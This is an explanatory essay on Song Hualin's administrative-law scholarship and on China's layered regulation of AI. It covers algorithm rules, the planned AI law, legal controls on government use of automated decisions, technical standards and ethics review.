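# Song Hualin on the administrative regulation of AI and algorithms in China

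## Who Song Hualin is and the Chinese rules he writes about

Song Hualin (宋华琳, born 1977) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, the law on what government bodies may do, how they must do it and how people can challenge them. He is a professor at Nankai University in Tianjin and dean of its law school. He worked on medicines, food safety and agency procedure before he turned to artificial intelligence. He asks how government should regulate new technology and how law should restrain officials who use AI. Since 2022 China has regulated AI mainly through a growing number of ministry-level rules. As of early December 2026 it has no single national statute on AI.

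### Career and writings

Song Hualin's fields are administrative law, government regulation, medical and health law, and network information law, according to his official profile from Nankai University Law School (*Song Hualin*, 2016). He received his doctorate in constitutional and administrative law from Zhejiang University in 2006 and has been a visiting scholar at Yale's centre for Chinese law. His monograph on drug administration law won several prizes, and a study of food safety standards won another in 2011. He has also taken part in thirteen expert consultations on making or revising laws and regulations.

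The profile lists two posts related to AI, with Song as director of the law school's research centre on network and information law and as a special researcher at the China New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategy Research Institute. These may be out of date, because the profile still lists him as vice dean. He is now dean, and the dean's message in Nankai University's guide for undergraduate applicants, *2026年本科招生报考指南* (2026), appears under his name.

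Four of his writings mark the way from procedure and medicines to AI:

- **2010, known by citation.** An article in the journal *行政法学研究* on the duty of English public authorities to give reasons for their decisions.
- **2018, full text.** Song and Meng (2018), in *人工智能在行政治理中的作用及其法律控制*, examine what AI can do in public administration and how law should control it. Meng Limian was a colleague at Nankai's law school.
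- **2024, abstract.** Song and Sun (2024), in *我国药品管理立法的制度史演进*, follow the history of China's drug administration law up to its 2019 revision.
- **Undated, abstract.** Song and Jia, in *藥品監管的地方立法空間*, ask how much room local lawmakers have in drug regulation.

Song cites the 2010 study in the AI article and returns to the duty to give reasons, which is one of the controls he wants on decisions made with AI. He and Meng call that article a preliminary attempt. It came out more than three years before China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect, so it doesn't show what he thinks of those rules or of chatbots.

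### What an administrative lawyer asks about AI

Suppose a regulator orders a video platform to change how its algorithm ranks clips for teenagers. A liability lawyer will want to know who owes compensation if the old ranking harmed somebody. A model safety engineer will want to know how the system behaves and whether the change improves it. An administrative lawyer will ask whether the agency had the power to issue the order or the matter belongs to another ministry, and whether the law gives the agency this kind of tool. They will also ask whether officials heard the platform and gave reasons, and where the platform can go if it thinks the order is wrong. Each field has to answer its own questions, because an order to change a harmful algorithm may still be unlawful, and a lawful one may not improve safety.

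Under Chinese law, a platform can challenge an agency's decision in two main ways. It can ask for administrative reconsideration, in which another government authority reviews the decision, or it can sue the agency in court. A court hearing such a case may also, on request, examine the document the agency relied on, but only if that document ranks below a formal ministry rule. This is one reason administrative lawyers care so much about the rank of a text.

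Regulation (规制) means that the government steers private conduct through rules, permits, standards, inspections, information duties and penalties, each of which is called a regulatory instrument. Some instruments restrict firms much more than others. A licence requirement keeps a firm out of the market until the agency agrees, while a simple filing duty lets it go ahead as long as it tells the agency what it is running. Risk-based regulation matches the strictness of rules and the effort of enforcement to the likelihood and size of harm, so a film recommender would face lighter demands than a system that sorts hospital patients. Ranking the risks is itself an official decision that benefits some and burdens others.

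Some instruments work without a direct command. Technical standards set out technical requirements. Firms in China must follow mandatory standards, but recommended ones bind only when a law, contract or regulator requires compliance. Soft law, such as ethics guidelines, shapes conduct without direct legal penalties. Chinese scholars use the term "cooperative governance" (合作治理) when firms, industry bodies, experts and the public share in making and applying the rules. This brings in knowledge that agencies lack, but it also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a bad rule.

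Due process (正当程序) refers to an agency's procedural duties towards the people it decides about, including openness, a hearing and reasons. What these duties require depends partly on the kind of decision. A bound decision follows from the law once officials have found the facts, as with a fixed fine for a fixed offence. A discretionary decision lets officials choose whether or how to act. The two can be hard to separate, because even a bound decision can depend on an indeterminate legal concept, a statutory term such as "public interest" that needs judgment in each case. Song and Meng use these distinctions to sort the decisions in which a machine might help from those that need a person.

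### The layers of Chinese AI rules

The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national statutes, which rank above the State Council's administrative regulations. Ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank below both. An agency that wants to move fast on AI can write its own rule, but the rule's lower rank limits the measures it can contain. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule cannot create a new licence. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, where no statute or State Council regulation covers the matter, it can set only warnings, public criticism and capped fines.

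Several general statutes already apply to AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the overall framework. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law deal more closely with data and security, Zhi said. Lawmakers also added provisions on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law.

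Most AI-specific rules are issued at the departmental level. Zhang Linghan, who directs the institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes these rules in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) as a series of responses to specific problems. The first were the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, which cover the systems that rank, filter and personalise what people see online. Regulators were worried about information bubbles, manipulated opinion, unfair competition and opaque decisions, and they responded with algorithm filing, security assessments, risk monitoring and enforcement against unlawful practices.

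Later in 2022, China issued provisions on "deep synthesis", its legal term for technology that produces realistic artificial images, sound and video. The service provider must label synthetic content, detect and correct misinformation, and file its algorithms. It must also ensure that its technology suppliers and users meet their own obligations. In effect, the state has given part of the policing to private firms, which Zhang treats as a way of regulating the whole chain of production. An administrative lawyer would also worry, though Zhang does not discuss this, that a user whose video the provider removes has no official decision to challenge, even though the state obliged the provider to act.

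The interim measures on generative AI followed in 2023. Systems that generate text, code or images have so many uses that regulators could no longer target one kind of service. They concentrated on services offered to users, especially the security of content, and left more room for developing the underlying models. Zhang takes the word "interim" as a sign that the measures leave space for a fuller AI law later. In 2025 regulators turned the 2022 labelling duty into separate measures on AI-generated content. In 2026 they added interim measures on systems that imitate human company, such as virtual companions. Providers of these systems must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine and give extra protection to vulnerable groups. Zhang mentions minors and the elderly as most at risk.

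Zhang's chronology is easy to accept, but the larger claim, that narrow rules made quickly let government keep pace with the technology, is harder to judge because Zhang gives no figures on enforcement or on harm before and after the rules. The method also complicates compliance. A firm that runs a talking AI companion with a synthetic face may have to satisfy the rules on generative AI, deep synthesis, labelling and human-like interaction at once, and has to work out for itself how they fit together.

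Standards and ethics documents fill in what the rules leave open. The labelling measures of 2025 impose a duty to label, and the accompanying national standards give the technical details. Ethics documents are looser; for instance, the ethical norms for AI that a national expert committee issued in 2021 carry no penalties.

Agencies also publish policy opinions (意见), which rank below departmental rules. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration released a draft policy opinion for public comment. According to Gao's report for the news agency Xinhua, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026), the draft contains twelve measures, which concern property rights in data that AI firms use, lawful use of data for training, encouragement to pay for data, and responsibility when data change hands. Even a final version would not have the force of a statute, but AI firms have good reason to study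 the draft because it shows how the agency intends to treat training data.

Provinces and cities write their own AI rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news weekly Liaowang, described this local legislation as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety. Song's work on medicines gives some reason for caution. Song and Jia found that local laws can add detail to national ones and adapt them to local conditions, but that some local lawmakers had used them to widen their own powers or had contradicted higher law. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to AI, because drug regulation has a detailed national statute against which a court or legislature can check local laws, and AI does not yet have one.

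### Where the general AI law stands

The AI law is on the official schedule but has no date. On 11 May 2026 the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published its own plan the same day. Legal Daily reported that the Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and left deliberation to be scheduled as circumstances allow. This makes the AI law a preparatory item, which has a weaker status than a bill listed for a reading within the year.

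Officials have since repeated the promise. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said the government would speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Wang Ruomeng, an official of the same commission, gave more detail on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang described work on a basic, comprehensive law and on separate legislation covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, together with safety standards and ethics norms for the whole life cycle of AI. The separate rules would therefore keep growing alongside the general law. Caixin added that China still had no dedicated national AI statute.

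The legislature has meanwhile dealt with AI piecemeal. In August it took up a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At its next session, which closed on 6 November, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and adopted new laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to the Antarctic, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). None of the new laws was a general AI law.

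Legal scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law, including the unofficial text in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The journal editors who introduced Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*, noted that the aims, structure and rules of such a law were still in dispute. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi proposed moving algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-level law when the time is right, to give them more authority. Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, said in the same interview that the statute should focus on a framework that settles who decides which matters, and by what procedure.

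## Legal limits on government's own use of AI

China's AI rules since 2022 mostly set out companies' duties to their users. In November 2018, Song and Meng asked what legal limits should apply to officials when an agency itself uses AI, for instance to draft a rule, choose which restaurant to inspect or fine a driver. No Chinese statute covered such automated decisions, so they reasoned from the general principle of due process.

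### What agencies do with AI

Officials who write rules have to find the related law, gather comments and check the draft against higher law. Software already helped with some of this in 2018. The legislative affairs commission of Tianjin's municipal people's congress had used a platform from PKULaw, a commercial legal database, since September 2014. The platform compares a document with a list of "sensitive words" and with the database, highlights words that may signal a problem and shows the relevant provisions. Staff then judge whether there is a conflict. On 2 February 2018, Shanghai opened a platform that records every step of rulemaking and sends drafts out for comment with one click. Both tools are modest, and Song and Meng call the Tianjin one a forerunner. They hope later systems will sort and summarise public comments and help officials answer them, since agencies rarely tell people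 what became of their suggestions.

They expect models to help with policymaking by simulating several options and comparing their likely costs and effects. They cite research in which machine learning predicted accounting fraud, election fraud and illegal fishing. This is the weakest part of the article because it gives no example of a Chinese agency making better policy by using a model.

The examples from inspection are stronger. In early 2018 Shanghai's food and drug regulator analysed data from meal-ordering platforms and picked out a first batch of fashionable restaurants that looked risky. Inspectors found that some were badly run and some were unlicensed. New York City similarly used machine learning to decide where to send building inspectors. Song and Meng don't report how many of the Shanghai restaurants turned out to be fine, so it is hard to tell whether the software chose better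 than an experienced inspector would have.

In traffic enforcement, software identifies apparent violations in camera data, the police review them, and the driver then receives a penalty notice. Chinese legal theory also treats an officer's hand signal at a junction as an administrative order, and Shanghai's 2018 pilot of smart traffic lights automated part of this signalling. Song and Meng think that once an agency has put its legal bases, penalty benchmarks, procedures and document templates into one system, the system might issue some enforcement decisions automatically or warn people about minor breaches.

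### Why officials should keep the decision

Agencies mostly used AI to establish facts, and more often for bound decisions than for discretionary ones. Song and Meng nevertheless reject a simple rule that machines should make the bound decisions, because a bound decision can depend on an indeterminate legal concept. Suppose a statute obliges an agency to waive a fee for anyone in "special hardship". The official has to weigh the household's circumstances and perhaps predict whether its income will recover. A system that compares income with a fixed threshold will misjudge a family just above the threshold that has heavy hospital bills, and the agency will record the mistake as a fact.

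Discretionary decisions pose a further difficulty. To use AI, an official must first reduce the case to a few indicators. The machine, which Song and Meng compare to a vending machine, then produces a decision based only on those indicators. Agencies may also come to favour rules that are easy to code. Song and Meng would therefore let AI help prepare discretionary decisions but not determine their substance.

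Part of this argument is now dated. Current language models can read a hardship claim in the applicant's own words and compare it with earlier cases, so officials need not fit everything into fixed fields. The point about authority is much less dated, because when a statute gives an official a choice, that official has to weigh the case and answer for the result, however good the model is.

Preparation and decision are harder to separate in practice. Liu Xing (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, describes a January 2019 document in which the State Council told agencies to develop AI aids for discretion in enforcement. Such aids make penalties more consistent, but officers can come to depend on them and overlook the particulars of a case. Shenzhen's municipal government, in an undated list of AI uses, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, describes a system to read medical bills in work-injury claims and filter out treatments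 unrelated to the injury. Formally, the system only supports the staff who review claims. Yet the whole dispute may be about whether a treatment is related to the injury, and a clerk with hundreds of bills to check may never look at what the software removed. Shi Lidong (2022), in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, found a similar problem in policing, where devices had come to govern officers as well as citizens. Shi wants agencies to build human intervention into the system from the start.

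Other scholars also consider the type of algorithm. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, separates algorithms that translate legal rules into code from those that learn their own rules. The danger with the first kind is that a private programmer changes the law while coding it. Fu Chuangyu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, would accept notice and consent for some fully automated decisions but demand an especially strict statutory basis for machine learning. Considering the type of algorithm improves on the 2018 scheme, because it is hard to show that a "bound" decision followed from the law if nobody can state the rule that a learning system applied.

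### Four risks

Discrimination gets the most space in the 2018 article. Fairness is hard to express as a formula, designers choose what to measure and how much each factor counts, and a system that keeps learning may produce results that nobody foresaw. The data can also be skewed. If inspectors have mostly visited small restaurants, their records will mostly show violations by small restaurants, and a model trained on those records will send inspectors back to them. Song and Meng want agencies to disclose, to some extent, where their data come from and to correct errors. They also distinguish three sources of opacity. A disclosure rule deals directly only with the first, state or commercial secrecy, and the other two are the public's inability to read code and machine learning that even its designers can't follow.

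Song and Meng's security risks include attacks on a system and physical harm from one that gets out of control, and they insist that people keep control of systems with some autonomy. Privacy is at risk because agencies already hold large amounts of information from routine work and from reports by firms, and AI lets them analyse much more of it. Song and Meng suggest anonymisation and clear limits on open government data. The later Personal Information Protection Law also limits the purposes for which personal information can be used. Zhang Qingbo's *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025) gives the example of a food safety regulator that passes personal information to the officers who enforce rules on street trading and other matters of urban order. The transfer is legally doubtful because the new use has no direct connection with the reason for collecting the information.

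The last risk Song and Meng identify is that government becomes less able to govern. Companies design many of the systems, and officials may not know how a system reaches its results. Song and Meng would require designers and operators to explain the main points to the agency, and would have enforcement officers help choose data and design the algorithm. In *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* (2025), Wang Xixin treats this as a shift in legal power. When data or code cause a wrong decision, the platform, the contractor and the agency that signed can each blame the others. Wang describes a condition from Danish law that Song and Meng do not set. An agency that can neither see into a system nor control in depth how it is programmed needs clear statutory authority to hand the work to a company.

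### Transparency, testing and reasons

Since agencies usually buy AI systems from companies, Song and Meng demand transparency from both. They argue that the public should be able to learn how the algorithm works, how developers built it, what they considered and what records they produced when validating it. Before using a system, the agency should explain how it makes decisions. If nobody can know that in advance, the agency should monitor the results and use them to work out how the system decides. It should also keep full operating records, like the "black box" that German law requires in automated cars, and regularly update the information it publishes because learning systems change.

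They advise against publishing all the code and data because doing so could expose sensitive personal data, help people get round the system, damage the developer's trade secrets and competitive position, or endanger national security.

Song and Meng say the system should then be tested. Testers should check whether it breaks the law or ethical norms, whether programmers coded the rules accurately, and whether the results are biased or arbitrary. They should try unexpected situations as well as normal ones. They need the data, the source code and the programmers' comments, so a company must show them its code even if it keeps it secret from the public. The agency should also evaluate the system's main functions and, where necessary, publish a report on its risks. Song and Meng don't say who should run the tests. This is a real omission, because an agency that has just paid for a system has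 little reason to look for its faults.

The duty to give reasons applies to the individual decision. It matters most when a decision harms someone or affects that person's right to be heard or to seek a remedy. The agency should be able to answer these questions:

- Which factors mattered most, and how much weight did each carry?
- Would a change in one factor change the decision, and which factors were decisive?
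- Why might similar cases end differently, or different cases end alike?

The agency has to explain the specific decision and its causes, but not the whole system. If it gives no reasons, the decision may be void or open to revocation.

### How the controls would work for a red-light fine

Song and Meng mention traffic cameras but don't show how their three controls would apply to a fine. For example, a driver might cross the stop line on a red light to let an ambulance through. A camera would photograph the car, and software would mark a violation.

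Under the transparency rule, the police would already have published what the system counts as running a red light and how they checked its accuracy. They would have kept the photographs, the time, the state of the signal and the software version. They could withhold images of other people's cars and the exact detection settings, which would help drivers evade the camera.

Before switching the system on, testers would have tested it on ordinary violations, broken signals, copied number plates, an officer waving traffic through and an ambulance behind a waiting car. If the software could not recognise the ambulance, the police would know to send such images to a person.

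The notice to the driver would give the place, time and legal rule, identify the car's position and the red signal as the decisive facts, and state that a green signal would have changed the result. If the car alongside also crossed the line but its driver wasn't fined, the police would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the ambulance was visible in only one of the photographs. The software has established where the car was, but an officer must decide whether making way for the ambulance excuses the driver, and the driver needs a chance to raise this before the fine becomes final.

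### The dispute over transparency

Shen Weiwei (2019) argued a year later, in *算法透明原则的迷思*, that algorithmic transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen defines it narrowly, as a duty to disclose source code, input data and results before anything goes wrong. An airport that published how it selects passengers for extra checks would help terrorists avoid them. Google once disclosed the basis of its search ranking, and junk websites used the information to climb the results. Disclosure can also breach privacy or reveal trade secrets. Shen accepts that disclosure sometimes works, as with the code of voting machines.

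Song and Meng also consider full disclosure infeasible, for much the same reasons. The harder challenge is that disclosure may achieve nothing even where it is feasible. Most people can't read code, complex programs interact unpredictably, and a learning system may have changed by the time anyone studies it. Companies can also bury the important part under masses of irrelevant material. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in open-source software. A published rule also may not be the one that officials applied. Even if a breath test's algorithm is public, the test can give a false reading because the probe is worn out or an officer took a bribe. Shen therefore prefers to rely mainly on accountability after the event, with transparency as a supplement.

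This is a strong objection to merely publishing a description of an algorithm, but a much weaker one to giving reasons for a particular fine, which let the driver compare the police's account with what happened. Shen lists explanation, testing and audit among the after-the-event tools, so much of what Song and Meng propose belongs with the tools Shen favours. Shen's point about machine learning is still a problem for their proposals, because an agency can't state the decisive factors if nobody can find them.

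An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, answers that researchers can often find them. People can directly inspect some models, such as simple decision trees. For others, researchers can fit a simpler model to part of the system, or change one input and see whether the result changes. The second method is close to Song and Meng's question about decisive factors. An also thinks transparency has a value that compensation can't replace, because people need to understand the systems that judge them to choose freely and keep their dignity.

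An sorts the duties by strictness:

- **Soft.** Organisations should publish source code and choose readable models, or explain why they don't.
- **Intermediate.** They must follow a fixed procedure when someone asks for an explanation, but may refuse some technical details if they give reasons.
- **Hard.** They must tell people that an algorithm is making the decision. If an agency fines someone without saying so, that person should be able to have the fine revoked and demand a human decision or a transparent algorithm.

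The scheme is persuasive on notice but gives agencies too much freedom in choosing a model. An leaves that choice open so that the law does not favour one technology. That is a good reason to leave companies alone, but an agency has no commercial freedom to protect, and it owes people its actual reasons for acting. A simpler model fitted afterwards only approximates the original, so it may give a driver a plausible but wrong explanation. Where a readable model works nearly as well, an agency should have to use it.

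Zhang Qingbo opposes relying on review after the event because it multiplies disputes and may come too late to restore what the person lost. Reviewing bodies without technical knowledge may also defer to the agency. If the police kept no record of the signal or the software version, a court will have little to examine, so even Shen's preferred approach needs to impose some duties in advance.

### What Chinese law now requires

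According to Wang Xixin's *China* (2026), a survey of the country's law, no national statute defines an automated administrative decision or gives agencies a general power to make one. The nearest general rule is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to make them transparent and fair. A person whose rights are significantly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by a machine alone. Article 24 does not mention agencies, but Wang applies it to them through Article 33, which extends the law to state organs except where the law has a special provision. The law has none on automated decisions.

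A small traffic fine may not count as a "major effect", but the driver still has rights under older law. Article 44 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires an agency, before it penalises people, to tell them the intended decision, its factual and legal grounds, and their right to respond. Similar duties apply when an agency takes coercive measures or refuses a licence. Zhang Qingbo concludes that an agency should explain the algorithm behind any unfavourable decision, whether or not the effect is major. This reading is sensible, but it stretches provisions that do not mention algorithms.

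Under Article 41 of the Penalty Law, an agency needs a basis in a statute or State Council regulation to collect evidence with cameras and other monitoring devices, and it must check the records before relying on them. Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, points out that the article doesn't cover a platform that issues the penalty automatically. Li would require new legal authority for any system that replaces officials in decisions that burden people. The gap matters because the police review that Song and Meng described is no longer universal. Wang Xixin's 2025 article describes roadside cameras that identify a violation, collect the evidence and review it with no human involved. It is unclear whether software can perform the check that Article 41 requires.

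Some decisions aren't covered by these duties at all. The Personal Information Protection Law protects individuals, so a restaurant company can't rely on Article 24 when a risk model selects it for inspection. The duty to give reasons before a penalty doesn't apply either, because an inspection isn't a penalty. The company may therefore face repeated inspections without learning why.

Zhang Qingbo's proposals would close several of these gaps. Agencies would publish a list of their automated decisions and justify each one. Before making an unfavourable decision, they would send the person a plain-language file explaining the algorithm's factors, their weights and their link to the case. An official would review the person's objections on request, and the system would keep a log that nobody could alter. Zhang would exclude detention, and decisions that depend heavily on discretion or judgment,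 from automated systems. German law already bars full automation where officials have discretion or a margin of judgment.

The government's recent guidance focuses more on getting agencies to use AI in an orderly way. On 10 October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration adopted guidelines on large AI models for all levels of government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidelines for deployment and application of large-scale AI models* (2025). China Daily (2025) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission co-issued them and that their aims include efficiency, safety and better decision-making. The translators' summary in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* mentions faster paperwork, more effective surveillance and the prediction of market swings and natural disasters. The guidelines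 also urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as higher-level ones. This should prevent waste, but it may leave the local officer who signs a decision further from anyone who understands the system. Wang Xixin notes that some local officers already have to refer faults in automated systems to higher authorities.

Enforcement is the weakest point. Wang Xixin reports that no citizen in China has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision. In the best-known scandal, in 2022, officials in Henan province turned the COVID-19 health codes of people who planned to protest over a banking fraud red, which restricted their movements. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted. The codes were supposed to reflect health risk, so a published account of the algorithm would not have explained why the protesters' codes were red. They would have learned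 more from a record of who had changed the codes, provided that a court or a supervising agency made the officials produce it.

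## Technical standards, ethics norms and shared regulation

Technical standards that no legislature has passed often determine whether a traffic camera is accurate enough to support a fine. They also determine much of what AI companies must do with data, labels and tests. Engineers, officials and company staff write these standards in committees. In 2006, twelve years before the article on AI in government, Song Hualin published work on the role of technical standards in court judgments.

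### How a standard comes to bind a company

Chinese national standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, such as GB 45438-2025 on labels for AI-generated content. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. GB/T 43697-2024, which grades data by the harm that its loss or misuse could cause, is one of these, but it can still affect what an AI company has to do with its training data.

*还强制性标准以本来面目* (Chen Jun and Liu Jingwei, 2024) describes how ministries lead the work on mandatory standards. The ministry in charge proposes a standard, organises the drafting, collects comments and arranges a technical review. The national standardisation authority approves the project and assigns a number, and the State Council issues the standard or authorises another body to do so. A recommended national standard, such as the one on data, involves fewer steps. According to *技术标准的法治逻辑与实现路径* (Sun Shidan,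 2024), the standardisation authority issues it directly, with help from a technical committee.

The next step is a link to a law. Article 21 of the Data Security Law sets up a national system for grading data and tells the authorities to list "important data", but it gives no method for recognising them. The standard supplies one, which Tang Hongyu and Wu Mengting (2026) set out in *论国家标准与新兴法律的可行衔接路径*. A company asks what would suffer if the data leaked or somebody altered, destroyed or misused them, and how badly:

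| What would suffer | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| The rights of an organisation or individual | General data | General data | General data |

A company that can't decide between two grades should choose the higher one.

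Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on hospital records. If a leak would harm only the patients, the records stay in the lowest grade no matter how severe the harm, and the patients have to rely on the separate law on personal information. If the records also show how an epidemic is moving through a city, and a leak would seriously harm the public interest, they are important data, and the Data Security Law requires regular risk assessments. The company may use another grading method, but the regulator may then grade the data differently.

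A regulator can tighten the link by naming a standard in a rule. In 2007 the Ministry of Public Security and other bodies issued measures on information security that told operators to follow or consult a list of standards. Most of these standards were only recommended, but Chen Jun and Liu conclude that the measures made them compulsory. The measures cited the standard on basic requirements only by name, and the national standard of that name dates from 2008, so companies had to follow a text that came out after the rule. This should worry an administrative lawyer, because whoever revised the standard could change companies' duties without amending the rule. Li and Cui (2026), in *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations*, find China's system for citing standards incomplete and look for improvements before, during and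 after lawmaking.

Chen Wei (2022) points out in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系* that a standard for a state of affairs, such as clean water, can't justify a penalty by itself. To punish a company, an agency has to find conduct that a law prohibits. For the hospital records, the offence would be failing to do a risk assessment, and the standard would only help to show that the company had to do one.

Agencies sometimes get this step wrong. Sun describes a noise case against a shipyard in Nantong in which the monitoring station applied residential limits instead of industrial ones and ignored the national measuring method. The appeal court refused to rely on the station's report. In Shanghai, officers cited a technical specification when they fined a resident more than 100,000 yuan for pruning a camphor tree the resident had bought. The resident paid without appealing, so no court decided whether the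 specification could support the fine.

If the company with the hospital records did sue, the court could, on Sun's account, use the data standard in either of two ways. If the standard is evidence of a fact, such as the harm a leak would do, the court can examine it fully, including whether it was needed and how the committee made it. If it is a legal ground for the agency's decision, the court gives it only a limited review, as it would a document below a ministry rule, and looks at which clauses the agency used and whether it applied them properly. Sun relies on another of Song's articles, from 2008, for this focus on application. Zhou, Meng and Li (2025), in *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases*, want judges to find the legal provision first, then its link to a standard, and then choose between competing standards. This order makes it harder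 for a judge to treat the standard as law.

### Song and his critics on the status of standards

Song's best-known contribution in this area is a 2008 article on the legal nature of technical standards. Chen Wei cites it for the argument that standards are not law, given how agencies make them, but are legal norms in substance because of their regulatory effect once a law refers to them. Sun counts Song among the scholars who consider both form and substance and conclude that standards are a kind of legal norm.

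Sun nevertheless lists Song's 2006 article with works that keep standards and law apart. The article examined how standards affect judgments, such as whether someone broke a contract or committed a crime. The two descriptions are compatible if Song is mainly interested in the effects of standards, because a document that is not formally a source of law can still determine what an official or judge decides. That interest would suit a scholar of regulation like Song, who helped translate *The Oxford Handbook of Regulation* into Chinese.

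Chen Wei objects that such accounts start from law and measure standards against it. In Chen Wei's view, a standard puts an uncertain fact into a usable form, for example by turning "polluted" into a measurable concentration. A law against substandard goods has legal force itself but doesn't give that force to the standard, just as a criminal law against carrying guns doesn't give legal force to guns.

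Chen Jun and Liu call this an "external constraint" (外部约束). They note that the Legislation Law doesn't list standards among the forms of law, and that the rules for drafting standards don't allow standards to include penalties. Even a mandatory standard is binding only because the Standardization Law requires people to follow it. Wu and Liu (2026), in *Technical Regulations under WTO/TBT Agreement*, likewise treat compulsion conferred by law as the decisive feature of the mandatory standards that China reports to the World Trade Organization as "technical regulations".

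Chen Jun and Liu argue, I think correctly, that standards get their force from the laws that cite them. Sun classes standards as technical legal norms but also traces their substantive force to those laws, so this part of the dispute is largely about classification, though the classification can change the result in court. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court held, in a dispute over rights in a plant variety, that a mandatory standard on soybeans had the force of an administrative regulation. Chen Jun and Liu consider this a mistake. They also criticise a 2008 judgment from Shanxi in which the court equated a wastewater standard with an administrative regulation and held a hospital's contract for sewage treatment void.

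They argue that standards are not even ordinary administrative documents, and point out that the Ministry of Agriculture and Shanghai exclude technical standards from their rules on such documents. But if courts agreed, a company might lose even the limited review that Sun describes.

Chen Wei treats a standard as a means of establishing facts, so a judge may replace it in a particular case if the evidence shows that it no longer does this well. The judge needs strong reasons and can't rewrite the standard for everyone else. In two of the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, the courts had no suitable standard to apply. In one, a shipyard had released iron into the sea, and the court accepted that a substance could be a pollutant even though the standards set no limit for it. In the other, which concerned light pollution, the court asked what an ordinary person could tolerate. Denying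 that standards are law can therefore leave judges with more freedom than Sun's limited review does.

Judges will seldom use that freedom. Chen Wei advises them to respect the standard in most cases because they lack the expertise and redoing the work would cost too much. Song's interest in effects remains useful because, if inspectors and judges usually follow the standard, the committee that wrote it has in practice decided most of the cases, wherever the standard's legal force comes from.

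Tang and Wu propose "restricted citation" (限制引用) as a compromise. A law would cite only the definitions, methods and conclusions it needs from a technical standard. It could take the meaning of "important data" from the data standard, but not that of "personal information", which a statute already defines. The authorities would first check the legality of any part that concerns the public interest or basic rights. Judges could not decide a case on a standard alone.

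Tang and Wu are less convincing on criminal law. They would let standards fill gaps in the definition of a crime, arguing that standards are less subject to administrative interference than regulations. But they also note that administrative bodies make the standards. A person could therefore go to prison under a definition that neither the legislature nor the State Council had approved.

### Ethics norms and the problem of empty review

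Ethics norms are further from binding law because they often lack measurable requirements. The expert committee's 2021 norms cover people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. They contain six general demands, such as fairness and privacy protection, and 18 more specific ones, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). In March 2022 the central Party and government offices made AI a priority field for the ethical governance of science, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (2023).

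The state has since moved towards making the review procedure compulsory. A draft regulation, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up an ethics review committee or pay an outside one. Under the draft, a company that ignored an ethics norm might face no direct penalty, but it would be legally required to submit its project to a committee. The government released a final trial version in April 2026.

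The ethical tests that Song and Meng wanted for government AI are feasible for some norms. A tester can see whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine, but can't check whether it "promotes fairness" until somebody decides which groups to compare and how large a difference matters. *人工智能伦理的法律性质* compares AI ethics with biomedical ethics and similarly concludes that AI ethics can become workable legal duties only if engineers can build the moral rule into the technology and the rule fits the particular use and the steps of the technical process.

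Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, thinks ethics review in China has become a formality because nobody has settled what it is for. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), Zhao argues that this is also why it is unclear what committees should review, by which criteria and in what order. Zhao treats the review as a judgment on whether an innovation is reasonable, and so as an ethical judgment. Under Zhao's proposal, only organisations in sensitive fields of research would have to set up a review committee. Regulators would then use both its findings and the results of a security risk assessment to choose what measures to take.

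Zhao's plan would probably produce fewer and more serious reviews than a general duty to have a committee. It would also make the reviews more than ethical advice, because their findings could lead to restrictions. A company facing restrictions should therefore be told the reasons and have a chance to respond, as it would before other official decisions that burden it.

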